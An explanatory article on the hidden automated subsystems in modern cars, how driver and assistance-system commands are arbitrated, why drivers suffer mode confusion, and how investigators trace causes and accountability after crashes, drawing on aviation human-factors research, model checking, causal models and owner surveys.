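# Hidden automated subsystems in cars: what drivers know of them, and why their errors are hard to trace

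## What lies between the driver's inputs and the wheels

A driver controls a car through a steering wheel, an accelerator, a brake, a gear selector and some switches. In older cars, most of these moved a cable, a rod or a column of fluid, which carried the driver's action more or less directly to the part being controlled. In a modern car, sensors measure the driver's inputs, computers calculate a response, and motors, pumps and valves carry it out. The same motors, pumps and valves also take commands from other parts of the car. A *subsystem* is a part of the vehicle that has its own sensing or control logic and can act without a command from the driver. A *driver assistance system* is a subsystem that warns the driver or takes over part of the braking, accelerating or steering.

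Drivers cannot see most of these subsystems at work, so on an ordinary trip they may not know what the car is about to do. After a crash, an investigator has the harder task of working out whether the driver, a subsystem or some interaction between them produced the fatal movement. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) ask how many people know the complex link between a car's brake pedal and its speed, and add that even domain experts "barely know the complete event/data flow initiated by just pressing one button". They say this in passing and offer no measurements, but the way the brake and accelerator pedals work makes it easy to believe.

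### One press of a pedal

The accelerator changed first. Clemson University's teaching page *Electronic Throttle Control* describes the old arrangement, in which the pedal pulls a cable that turns a butterfly valve in the throttle. The valve sets how much air reaches the cylinders, and so how hard the engine pulls. A cable can stick or fray, but a mechanic can follow it by hand. With an electronic throttle, the pedal moves a sensor that sends a signal to the engine's control unit, a small computer. The control unit drives an electric motor that opens the valve, and another sensor reports the valve's position so that the control unit can correct any error. Engineers call this drive-by-wire. Cruise control, traction control and stability control can then take over the throttle too, which Clemson University counts as a major advantage.

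The car's computers convert the pedal press in several steps. AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Application Interfaces of the Powertrain Engine Domain* (2024) describes a typical sequence, though a given car may differ. AUTOSAR is a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that writes shared software standards. One piece of software turns the sensor's reading into a percentage and checks that the reading is plausible. The next turns the percentage into a request for torque, the turning force at the wheels. This conversion is adjustable, so a "sport" setting can request more torque for the same pedal travel. A coordinator then receives this request along with others from cruise control, stability control and the gearbox, which may request less torque briefly while it changes gear. Only the coordinator's result goes to the engine.

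A petrol engine's control software can change torque by moving the throttle or by shifting the ignition timing. The throttle acts slowly, since air takes time to fill the engine, while ignition timing acts almost at once. So the software can open the throttle early and hold the torque down with late ignition, which keeps extra torque available for a sudden request. An open throttle valve is therefore poor evidence that the driver is pressing the accelerator.

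Brakes have stayed more mechanical. In the conventional design, which is more than a century old according to InsideEVs' *Brembo Sensify new braking system*, the pedal pushes hydraulic fluid through lines to the wheels. In electric and hybrid cars, the motors can also slow the car by running as generators, which charges the battery. The car therefore has to divide the braking from each pedal press between the motor and the friction brakes, and the driver should not notice the division, according to The Autopian's *Why an Electric Car's Brakes Work Differently Than a Gas Car's*.

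BWI Group's *Optimising brake pedal feel through software* describes one supplier's solution. A travel sensor and a pressure sensor measure the driver's input, a control unit calculates how to provide the braking requested, and a motor builds up hydraulic pressure at the wheels. The split between friction braking and regenerative braking, which charges the battery, changes with conditions. A nearly full battery cannot absorb much energy, so the friction brakes must provide more of the braking for the same press of the pedal. Software also sets the resistance under the driver's foot, which engineers can make firm for a sports model and light for a saloon. BWI Group says the motor builds pressure about three times as fast as the older vacuum booster, which matters when the car brakes by itself in an emergency. A direct hydraulic path from the pedal to the brakes remains, so the driver can still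 stop the car if every electronic system fails.

Newer designs drop that path. Bosch has driven a test car with no mechanical connection between pedal and brakes about 3,300 kilometres to the Arctic Circle. In May 2026, Brembo's press release *The New Standard Begins* announced large-scale production of a comparable system for an unnamed carmaker. Makers of such systems replace the mechanical backup with duplication. ZF doubles all connections and systems, as aircraft builders do, according to S&P Global's *ZF develops electric brake-by-wire system for future software-defined vehicles*.

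On most cars the brake pedal buzzes when the anti-lock brakes cut in. The buzz was never meant as a signal, but drivers can tell from it that a subsystem is working. Autofile's *Brake-by-wire on its way* points out that the buzz will vanish once the brakes no longer push back on the pedal.

### When commands compete

*Arbitration* is the set of software rules that determine which of several competing commands reaches the brakes, motor or steering. AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Application Interface of AD/ADAS vehicle motion control* (2022) gives a reference design for three driver assistance systems. *Adaptive cruise control* (ACC) holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. *Automatic emergency braking* (AEB) brakes the car when its software calculates that a collision is imminent. *Lane keeping assistance* (LKA) steers to keep the car in its lane.

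In this design, ACC and AEB each send a target acceleration to a manager component, and LKA sends it a target curvature for the car's path. The manager selects among these requests and checks for an *override*, a driver input that takes priority over an automated command, whether or not it also switches the automation off. It passes the result to a second manager, which converts it into commands for the motor, brakes and steering.

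The driver's accelerator pedal enters the calculation as one more acceleration request, and the rule for combining it depends on which subsystem is asking:

- with ACC: *a* = max(*a*<sub>driver</sub>, *a*<sub>ACC</sub>)
- with AEB: *a* = min(*a*<sub>driver</sub>, *a*<sub>AEB</sub>)

Here *a* is acceleration in metres per second squared, and braking is negative. Suppose the driver presses the accelerator, requesting +1, while the car in front is slowing down. If ACC requests −2, the larger number is +1, so the driver overrides ACC and the car speeds up. If AEB requests −8, the smaller number is −8, so AEB overrides the driver and the car brakes hard, although the driver's foot has not moved.

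This rule makes sense because ACC is a convenience, and a driver who wants to go faster should be able to, while AEB is for the moment when the driver has misread the road. But carmakers can depart from it. In the reference design, the AEB software also receives information about whether the driver is overriding with the accelerator, brake or steering wheel, so a carmaker could let a firm enough push on the accelerator cancel the braking. AUTOSAR notes that the detailed behaviour of ACC, AEB and LKA differs between manufacturers, so what a driver learned about priorities in one car may be wrong in another.

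A request that passes this stage may be limited further. AUTOSAR's document on the engine side gives an example, explicitly not a standard, in which the coordinator first compares the driver's torque request with the one from the speed control software, then lets stability control cap or raise the result. A driver who has overridden the cruise control can therefore still get less power than they request with the pedal, for example on a wet bend. Clemson University describes a safeguard that gives the brake priority when the driver presses both pedals.

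AUTOSAR's reference design includes a signal that shows whether the driver's request or the system's took priority, with separate values for the motor and the brakes (0 for the driver, 1 for the system). An investigator would want this information after a crash, but the signal passes from one software component to another and is lost almost immediately unless a module stores it.

### How the subsystems start

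What triggers a subsystem largely determines whether a driver ever has occasion to learn about it, so sorting them by trigger is useful.

Some subsystems are on from the start of every trip without the driver requesting them. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply the brake pressure when a wheel is about to lock, and electronic stability control brakes single wheels to stop a skid. A careful driver may go for months without feeling either. Many cars have a button that weakens stability control or suspends it for a while. There are many other such subsystems. AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Application Interfaces of the Chassis Domain* (2024) lists separate software components for functions including stability control, roll stability, holding the car at a standstill, the electric parking brake and stabilising the steering.

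Other systems, usually including AEB and in many cars LKA, are on by default, but the driver can switch them off. ACC and *partial automation* start only when the driver presses a button. Partial automation steers and controls speed together, while the driver must supervise constantly and remains responsible.

A single car can have all of these. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes in detail the equipment of the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, an electric SUV. Its *forward collision warning* (FCW), which alerts the driver to a hazard ahead but does not brake, is always on, and the driver cannot turn it off. Its AEB is on by default. The driver can turn it off after starting the car, but it comes back on at the next start. The driver must turn on ACC and BlueCruise, Ford's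 partial automation, which combines ACC with a function that keeps the car centred in its lane. BlueCruise has a subscription-only hands-free mode for certain mapped highways and a hands-required mode for other roads.

These functions depend on one another less than a driver might suppose. On the Mach-E, BlueCruise can steer the car down a highway whether automatic emergency braking is on or off, so using it doesn't guarantee that this basic protection is active. BlueCruise also runs with or without Intelligent ACC, a version of ACC that adjusts to the posted speed limit, so two Mach-Es in BlueCruise may respond differently to the same speed sign.

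### The SAE levels

The usual vocabulary for automation in cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which sorts it into six levels.

| Level | What the system does while engaged | What remains for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on a sustained basis | All of the driving |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | The rest, with constant supervision |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Constant supervision, and taking over when the system fails |
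| 3 | All of the driving, under set conditions | Taking over on request |
| 4 | All of the driving, and its own fallback, under set conditions | Nothing while those conditions hold |
| 5 | All of the driving, on any road a person could manage | Nothing |

Adaptive cruise control alone is Level 1. Partial automation is Level 2, and the driver has to supervise it at every moment, even though the car may seem to need less supervision when riding in it. The levels describe the function in use, so one car can move between Levels 0, 1 and 2 during a single trip.

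A car's level of driving automation does not show which hidden subsystems it has. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes warning systems from the levels because a warning neither does any of the driving nor changes the driver's role in it. Emergency interventions are also excluded because, according to the 2016 edition, they last only a moment and the driver's role stays the same. That is a fair way to divide up responsibility, but a "Level 0" car may still brake hard or nudge the steering wheel by itself.

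### What a driver may not know

A driver can be ignorant of a subsystem in at least four ways, and they call for different remedies.

Drivers may not know that a car has a particular automated subsystem. For example, someone who changes lanes without signalling in a rental car may feel the wheel pull back and suspect a steering fault, because they didn't know the car had lane-keeping assist (LKA). Knowing which assistance systems one's own car has is called *ownership awareness*, and surveys show that owners are often wrong about this.

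The driver may know that the subsystem exists and be wrong about whether it is active. ACC in AUTOSAR's reference design can be off, on standby or on, and standby looks much like on until the car ahead brakes. In a Mach-E, a driver using hands-free BlueCruise might press the accelerator to pass a truck and exceed 80 mph, at which point the car switches to hands-required mode. The icon on the instrument panel changes, but the driver is watching the truck and keeps their hands in their lap. *Mode awareness* means knowing which automated functions the car has and which of them are active at the moment. This driver has *mode confusion*, a mistaken belief about which function is active or what it will do. The mistake is more likely if the car gives no sign of the change. A *silent failure* is a failure or disengagement of automation that gives the driver no warning, as when the steering assistance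 loses the lane markings in heavy rain and stops steering.

The limits of a subsystem are harder to discover, because a driver can use it for years without encountering them. A commuter who sets ACC at 70 mph may come to rely on it because the car slows whenever it comes up behind slower traffic. But above 65 mph, the Mach-E's ACC does not slow for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it made this choice because at long range the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped cars, and sudden braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The choice is defensible, but the owner's manual leaves out the 65 mph rule and warns only in general terms that ACC is not a system for avoiding crashes. Drivers therefore can't learn the rule from the manual or from experience with moving traffic.

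Finally, a driver may not know whether a subsystem or their own input takes priority. For example, a driver with ACC engaged may rest a foot lightly on the accelerator, perhaps out of habit. When traffic slows, ACC commands braking, but under the larger-number rule the accelerator input overrides it and the car keeps going. The driver knows that ACC is present and on, and may even know its limits, but expects the car to brake while their own foot is preventing it.

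### What the driver sees and what the car keeps

Drivers can tell what these systems are doing only from the dashboard and from what they feel through the seat, pedals and steering wheel. The dashboard shows some systems in a little detail. The Mach-E has distinct icons for the two BlueCruise modes, and its FCW uses both a picture and a chime. Anti-lock brakes and stability control generally get one lamp each. The dashboard doesn't show arbitration unless the carmaker chooses to display it, so a driver who feels the car slow down must guess whether ACC, AEB or the motor's energy recovery is responsible. The speedometer reading is also a product of software. AUTOSAR's reference design has separate signals for the car's estimated speed and the displayed speed, and it sends both to ACC.

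Dashboard messages disappear, so anyone who wants to reconstruct what happened needs a record. Cars keep several kinds, and people often call all of them "black boxes". The *event data recorder* (EDR) stores a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash, typically including speed, pedal use and seat belt status. It usually sits in the module that fires the airbags. It was designed to record collisions, so it may hold little or no information about which assistance system was engaged.

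Other control units in the car keep their own logs, which range from fault codes that a garage can read to driver assistance data that often only the manufacturer can interpret. In the Mach-E, several modules can record some crash-related information and a limited amount about the assistance systems. *Telematics* is the wireless transmission of vehicle data to the manufacturer. The Mach-E does this over its own Wi-Fi or cellular connection, and only if the owner has consented. Telematics data can survive the destruction of the car, but they include only what the manufacturer chose to collect, at the intervals it chose. They are also one way for a company to learn of a crash, which matters in the United States because the *Standing General Order* (SGO) of 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automation.

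Countries differ in what they require cars to record, and carmakers decide much of the rest. By design, nothing in the Mach-E records whether Intelligent ACC was operating or what speed limit the car had detected. If the camera misreads a sign and the car speeds up to match, the car's data will not show the mistaken limit.

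## Theories of mode confusion and of tracing faults

Airline pilots supervised complex automation before most drivers did, so much of the theory about losing track of what automation is doing comes from aviation. The theory about tracing faults comes largely from computer science and the study of causation. Both deal with machines whose internal state a person cannot observe.

### Mode errors and automation surprises

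A *mode* is a setting that changes what a machine does with the same input. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a universal remote control. Someone watching a film presses "mute" when the phone rings, and nothing happens because the remote is still set to operate the video recorder. This is a *mode error*, in which a person does something that suits one mode while the machine is in another.

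Unlike the remote, which changes mode only when somebody presses a button, an autopilot can also change mode by itself, in response to its sensors or internal limits. A pilot can therefore be wrong about the mode without having pressed a wrong button. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with crews to describe *automation surprises*, in which the autopilot does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected. Pilots typically asked "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

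A wrong entry, or a mode change that nobody commanded, creates a mismatch between what the automation will do and what the crew expects it to do. Crews generally discovered the mismatch later, when the aircraft behaved oddly, rather than from their displays. For example, the aircraft might fly through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. Sometimes the crew then had too little time to recover.

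A driver may have even less time. Suppose lane centring stops on a motorway and the car drifts sideways at half a metre per second. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so it reaches the line in 1.7 seconds. A driver whose only cue is the car's movement will need part of that time to notice the drift.

Woods and Sarter found that automation is most likely to surprise operators when it acts without an immediately preceding command, the operator's understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next. A silent loss of steering assistance can meet all three conditions. In *Aviation Automation* (1997), Billings traced the main problems to complexity, autonomy, opacity and coupling, which means that a change in one part of the system affects others.

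A clearer display may not prevent mode confusion, because pilots miss mode changes even on displays designed to show them. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that an airliner's main display draws a temporary green box around a new mode, and that pilots miss 30–40 percent of these changes, according to Boeing research. That figure describes trained crews in a cockpit, so it can't be applied directly to drivers, but it does show that a dashboard icon is weak evidence that the driver knew the mode.

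Woods and Sarter attribute automation surprises to poor coordination between people and machines, rather than to human error or too much automation. They think skilled crews usually hide the effects of this poor coordination. Pilots learn workarounds, avoid awkward modes and know when to switch the automation off. Most drivers get no comparable training and have no second pilot to check them. But a car has fewer modes than an airliner, and its driver can usually see the hazard through the windscreen. The theory can explain how surprises arise in cars, but it does not predict how often drivers will have them.

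### A car that even an expert could not predict

Better knowledge of the machine does not always help. Andre and Degani describe how Degani, driving in slow traffic on a rainy night, set conventional cruise control to 40 mph. When traffic sped up, Degani pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 mph for some ten miles, long enough to forget that cruise control was still engaged. On the exit ramp, Degani lifted off the accelerator, expecting the car to coast. When the car slowed to just below 40 mph, cruise control resumed with a jolt, and Degani lost control of the car as it entered an intersection, which luckily was empty.

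Andre and Degani then mapped the system's states. The driver controls the speed both when the main switch is on with no speed set and when the accelerator is overriding a set speed. The switches were in the same position in both states, and this car had no light to distinguish them. When the driver lifts off the accelerator, the car keeps slowing in the first state but holds 40 mph in the second.

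So even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not predict the car's behaviour from its controls, and would have to remember what they had pressed ten miles earlier. An indicator for "engaged, driver overriding" would solve this problem, but a better manual would not. The same analysis applies whenever two internal states look alike to the driver but lead to different behaviour.

### Comparing the machine with the operator's beliefs

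In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002), John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, sets out his method of searching for such problems automatically. The analyst writes one description of the machine's possible states and the events that move it between them, and another that does the same for the beliefs of a plausible operator. A program then runs both descriptions through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence that makes them disagree. This exhaustive search is called *model checking*.

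Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed a "capture" function to end the climb there. Near the target, the autopilot switched to a mode for levelling off and disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, and because capture was disarmed, nothing would stop the climb. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500 after the captain intervened.

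The model needs very little detail. It represents the autopilot by its current mode and whether capture is armed. It represents the pilot's belief by a single yes-or-no value, which is "yes" while the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the chosen altitude. Machine and belief agree as long as this holds:

*pilot expects a stop* = *capture is armed* OR *autopilot is levelling off*

The program found this sequence in 0.24 seconds:

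| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot arms capture | Will stop at the chosen altitude | Will stop |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off, capture disarmed | Will stop |
| Pilot selects a climb rate | Will climb without limit | Will stop |

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the flaw by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby ran the search on the repaired design, he found a new mismatch. If the pilot told the autopilot to hold its current altitude during the climb, the repaired version disarmed capture, although the pilot would still expect it to work later. Correcting that exposed another mismatch, over the effect of pressing the capture button twice. After one more change, the program found no mismatch in any of the seven reachable states. Repairing one function can easily violate users'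 expectations about another, which is also a risk when a carmaker updates software that drivers have already learned to use.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief flip at random. The search then found many errors, which disappeared once the model included a light showing whether capture was armed and a pilot who read it before every action. This safeguard is weaker for a driver supervising partial automation, because the pilot in the model needs a correct belief when acting, while a driver's mistake may be failing to act. A driver who thinks the car is steering has no particular reason to look at the icon.

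Such a model assumes what the pilot believes, which critics could question because nobody knows what a particular pilot thinks. Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, argues that precise knowledge is usually unnecessary because most reported surprises come from designs so poor that no plausible set of beliefs could fit them. Similar analyses of Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 autopilots reproduced known surprises and traced them to changes of state that the pilot could not see.

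Rushby also proposed testing designs against simplified beliefs, using Denis Javaux's theory that people forget rules they rarely need and merge rules that seem similar. For example, a driver might forget ACC's exception for stationary vehicles.

Model checking finds possible misunderstandings but does not estimate how often they occur. Rushby also notes that it leaves out problems of attention and of recalling the right mental model. To include more of the situation, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) later combined model checking with simulations of pilots and automation in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*.

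In *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Shaikh and Krishnan (2013) modelled the driver, the road vehicle and its surroundings together. Their case study was a convoy with adaptive cruise control and tired drivers. Where they had no evidence for how fatigue and other factors combine, they had the program try several possible formulas. Any error the program finds is an error in the modelled system, but finding none rules out errors only within the number of steps searched. Both kinds of result depend on the assumptions about the driver.

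### Estimating how likely a mistaken belief is

Shaikh and Krishnan cite a study in which up to a third of drivers had at some point forgotten whether adaptive cruise control (ACC) was engaged. Researchers need a probabilistic model to work with frequencies like this.

*A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* provides one. A hidden Markov model describes something that moves between states that an observer cannot see directly. Here the hidden states are the car's modes, and the driver's beliefs are uncertain observations of them. The model has two sets of probabilities:

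- *a*<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that the car moves from mode *i* to mode *j* in the next time step.
- *b*<sub>ik</sub> is the probability that the driver believes the car is in mode *k* when it is actually in mode *i*.

For each mode *i*, the *a* values add up to 1, and so do the *b* values. In the framework, a *miss* occurs when the driver wrongly believes that automation is on and fails to act. A *false alarm* occurs when the driver believes action is necessary although automation is on. A miss is usually more dangerous, but a driver who acts against a working system can also cause trouble.

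The framework's example of a commercial car is the Tesla Model S. In the version described, one pull of a lever started ACC, and two quick pulls also started automated steering. If the car registered only one of the two pulls, the driver might sit back while nobody was steering. Turning the steering wheel switched off automated steering but left ACC on, so a driver could believe they had taken over completely while the car still controlled the speed.

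In a made-up example, lane centring has a 0.02 probability of dropping out silently in each minute and does not come back on. After ten minutes, the probability that it is still on is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.82. The driver has had no signal, so they are as sure as at the start that it is on. There is now about an 18% chance that they are relying on steering assistance that has stopped. After 35 minutes, lane centring is more likely to be off than on.

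If the driver instead checks an accurate icon every five minutes, the chance of a mistaken belief returns to zero at each check and rises to about 10% just before the next one (1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>). If the car shows a warning that drivers notice 65% of the time, the chance of a mistaken belief after ten minutes is about 6%, assuming drivers who miss the warning never find out. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real car. In practice, dropouts would probably cluster in rain or on worn road markings, and some drivers would become more careful there.

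In a basic hidden Markov model, the driver's belief depends only on the current mode, but a real belief also depends on when the driver last looked and what they meant to do. The Tesla example handles this by splitting "ACC on" into three modes, depending on how the driver reached it. That works for a few situations, but the number of modes grows quickly as more of the history matters. The framework is therefore most useful for organising measurements of drivers, and it needs those measurements before it can predict anything about a particular car.

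*Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) lists mode confusion among the problems for Level 3 cars too. Drivers of these cars need to know whether they may still leave the driving to the car, so if they mistake the mode, they also misunderstand their own role.

### Why a fault may leave no clear trace

After a crash, an investigator might examine each subsystem and find that it works. The cause could still be a *feature interaction*, in which functions that each work as intended produce an unwanted result together. The MD-88 surprise was a feature interaction between the climb mode and the capture function.

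The number of possible combinations grows quickly as subsystems are added. Ten subsystems give 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If each can be on or off, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 configurations, and with twenty subsystems there are over a million. These counts leave out speed, weather, driver inputs and the order in which the subsystems act. Engineers can reduce the problem by sending all commands through a few arbitration components and restricting what each subsystem may request. Many combinations will therefore be harmless, but engineers cannot road-test them all. According to *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), the safety researchers Koopman and Wagner argued in 2018 that whole-vehicle tests could not by themselves provide enough confidence to deploy automated driving.

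Other faults come and go. A loose connector may lose contact only over a certain bump, low sun may blind a camera for two seconds, or two messages may occasionally arrive in the wrong order. These faults may leave no broken part. If a fault occurs on average once in 10,000 hours of driving, an investigator who runs the same car for 100 hours has about a 1% chance of seeing it, so a test that finds nothing is almost no evidence against the fault. A fault code would help, but only if engineers anticipated the problem and wrote software to detect it.

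Even a detailed log can be misleading, because the car may not have fully carried out a request that the log records. If a log shows AEB requesting a deceleration of 8 m/s² but the car slowed at only 3 m/s², arbitration may have reduced the request, the brakes may have failed to deliver it, or the road may have been too slippery. To tell which, the investigator needs the request, the command that arbitration sent to the brakes, and the measured response, all with synchronized timestamps. Similarly, a pedal reading records the output of a sensor, and the investigator has to infer from it what the driver's foot did.

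Software updates can also make faults harder to trace. If the manufacturer updates the car after a crash, a test may run different code from what was running in the crash. Testing an identical car has the same problem if that car has received a newer version. A fair reconstruction needs the exact software version and its adjustable settings. If the manufacturer has kept both, investigators may still be able to do this after an update.

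### What it means to say that something caused a crash

Even with a perfect log, people can disagree about what counts as a cause. A common legal test asks whether the crash would have happened "but for" a particular act. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) shows how this test can fail, using an example in which Alice is texting at the wheel, Bob runs a red light, and their cars collide. If either mistake alone was enough to cause the crash, it would still have happened without the other, so the test counts neither as a cause.

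The same thing could happen inside a car. If the driver and a faulty lane keeping system both steer left at the same time, each hard enough to cross the line, the car would still cross it without one of the inputs. Kacianka and Pretschner therefore use the definition of an *actual cause* developed by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, an event can be a cause if changing it would have changed the outcome, with the other facts held fixed in some suitable way. The definition also excludes irrelevant extra events. In every version of the definition, the steering inputs count as causes, individually in some versions and jointly in another.

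To apply the definition, the analyst needs a *structural causal model*, which is a set of variables and equations showing how they affect each other. Kacianka and Pretschner use the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, as their example. In a simplified model where each variable is true or false, the car avoids the pedestrian if the software, the emergency brake or the safety driver changes its course:

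*avoids pedestrian* = *software acts* OR *emergency brake acts* OR *driver acts*

If none of them acts, the car hits the pedestrian. Changing "driver acts" to true would prevent the collision, so the driver's failure to act is a cause in this model, as is the software's failure to act at Uber. If the driver cannot affect the car's course, the driver's term disappears and the driver is no longer a cause. Engineers' decisions about who can control the car thus limit who can later count as a cause of a crash. Kacianka and Pretschner note that keeping a person in control may suit manufacturers because the system can make mistakes "without clear accountability of the manufacturer".

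The result also depends on easily overlooked details of the model, so two analysts who agree on the facts could reach different conclusions. Kacianka and Pretschner exclude Volvo, which built the car, because Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency brake, but their equations don't support this. A single variable both activates Uber's software and disables Volvo's brake. Every collision in the model therefore happens when that variable is false, so Volvo's brake is still available and could have prevented the crash. Using separate variables for Uber's software and Uber's decision to disable the brake would exclude Volvo.

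### Who is accountable

A faulty sensor can be a cause, but it cannot be held accountable, because accountability, for Kacianka and Pretschner, requires a person or an organisation that had a responsibility and can answer for the outcome. Their earlier *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) applies three definitions of accountability to an example based on the Tempe crash. The definitions come from the psychologist Angela Hall and colleagues, the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, and RACI, a scheme organisations use to assign roles.

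| Definition | Question in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Could someone evaluate what this component did? | Yes for the chassis and the driving software |
| Lindberg | Who knew about this component and could have corrected it? | The safety driver for the chassis, Uber for the software |
| RACI, as adapted | Who is responsible for a component that caused the crash? | Uber |

These results depend on assumptions that fill gaps in the evidence, so they are not findings about the real crash. If nothing but the car's laser sensor could have detected the pedestrian in time, the safety driver could not have prevented the collision. The driver is then no longer accountable under Lindberg's definition, while Hall's result stays the same. A dispute over who was accountable may therefore be about both the facts and the definition, and more data can settle only the factual part.

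The causal model also helps engineers decide what to record. They must log the inputs from outside the model, such as the driver's actions. If the equations are correct, an investigator can calculate the rest. Sometimes engineers can show that a variable is not needed to answer a particular question and leave it out, which saves storage and protects privacy. For example, to isolate the effect of Uber's software in one version of the model, they must account for either Uber's decisions or the emergency brake, so they need not record both.

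Logging only the inputs and calculating the other values later is risky with intermittent faults. If a connector fails for half a second, the system stops following its equations, so values calculated from them will hide the failure. Logs intended for crash investigation should therefore include some intermediate commands as well as the original inputs. *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* also compares the car's log with outside evidence, such as video and witnesses, to find events that the car missed, such as a pedestrian whom the sensors never detected.

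The method's biggest practical weakness is that someone has to build the model, which Kacianka and Pretschner acknowledge is still hard for systems that combine people and machines. The manufacturer usually knows most about how the car works and may have an interest in the answer. Still, writing the assumptions down lets others challenge them. If they aren't written down, an inquiry may stop too soon. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how people commonly attribute a failure to the individuals closest to it and assume the rest of the system worked.

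### Learned driving models

Engineers can read the arbitration rules in conventional software, even when the rules are complicated. A learned driving model gets its behaviour from training data. In an *end-to-end* model, a neural network may produce steering commands directly from camera images. Its calculations depend on a very large number of trained values, and there may be no line of code that specifies when it should brake or turn.

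*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) reviewed earlier attempts to explain such systems and found that much research on explainable AI dealt with individual neurons or single networks. Only a handful of studies addressed complete systems of interacting parts. Crash investigators often need explanations of the complete system, because knowing that a network recognised a cyclist does not explain why the car failed to slow if another component blocked the braking request.

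Omeiza and colleagues use an example from the International Telecommunication Union in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl named Molly and there are no witnesses. They suggest the car should be able to provide its observations and the road rules and signs it acted on. This would give investigators useful clues, but a fluent explanation produced afterwards may not match the calculation that controlled the car, so they would need to check it against recorded data.

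Investigators can also experiment on a learned model. With the original images and the exact version of the model, they could replay the moments before a crash, remove a shadow from the images and see whether the steering changes. This is a counterfactual test like those in a causal model. Even if nobody can state the model's general rule, the test can show that the shadow affected the steering in that scene, though not what the model would do in every other scene.

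Formal verification aims to give a broader guarantee by proving that a system meets a requirement for every input in a defined range. *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (2024) considers how to verify a real driving system made of different kinds of components. This is difficult because a proof about a readable controller does not cover a neural network that gives it wrong information.

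*Testing Between the Test Cases* applies formal verification to end-to-end steering. It uses simulated images from a fixed camera position as the ends of a range of conditions, then calculates limits on the steering between them. For a range from clear air to fog, for example, the aim would be to cover the intermediate conditions without testing each one. The method must then connect the result for single images to continuous driving, where every steering command changes the next camera image.

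Formal verification is a promising way to audit a model whose rules nobody can read, but its guarantee covers only the disturbances that analysts choose. A proof about fog, for example, would not help much if the crash involved glare that they had left out. *Testing Between the Test Cases* identifies the description of disturbances, not the proof software, as the main limit on applying formal methods to driving. It also calls formal verification of end-to-end driving under realistic disturbances largely unexplored.

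### When software makes a crash easier to trace

Software should arguably make cars easier to investigate than mechanical controls did. If a throttle cable sticks and then comes free, a mechanic may find wear, but there is no record of when it stuck or how far the driver pressed the pedal. An electronic system can store the pedal and throttle positions many times a second. Investigators can also rerun the same software, changing one input at a time, and check whether other cars had the same fault.

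This argument holds when the car records the relevant signals often enough, with accurate timestamps, and the record survives the crash. Investigators also need the car's exact software and settings, documentation to interpret the data, a test system that reproduces the original timing and, for a learned model, the sensor data it received. Under these conditions, investigators may be able to trace even a fault that leaves no physical damage, and the record may clear a driver they would otherwise have blamed.

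Cars do not always meet these conditions. They may not store the signal that shows whose request had priority, and often only the manufacturer can interpret the driver assistance data.

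## Surveys of what owners know about their cars

The operators in Rushby's models know that a function exists but are wrong about its state, whereas many car owners do not know which functions their car has. In 2018, University of Iowa researchers surveyed owners of recent cars for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. About one in six did not know whether their car had automatic emergency braking (AEB). Nearly 40% of owners with AEB or forward collision warning (FCW) did not know the system's limits or confused the two systems. The one-in-six figure counts only owners who said they did not know. To identify owners who are sure but wrong, researchers need to know which systems each car has.

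### Checking the answers against the car

Surveys of driver assistance calculate the share of owners who use a system by dividing the number who use it by the number who have it. In *Addressing the awareness gap* (2020), Harms, Bingen and Steffens pointed out that these surveys had usually taken both numbers from the owners, without checking which systems the cars had. They instead asked 1,355 Dutch business drivers for their licence plate numbers, looked up each car's specifications and compared them with the driver's answers.

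*How often do people use ITS/ADAS provisions in their vehicles?*, a fact sheet from SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, reports that almost all drivers of the 1,276 cars with cruise control knew they had it, but fewer than half the drivers of the 267 cars with an emergency brake knew they had one. Other drivers said they had systems that their car's specifications did not include. Drivers who knew they had a system generally said they used it, so some of the drivers whom earlier surveys counted as not using a system probably didn't know they had it.

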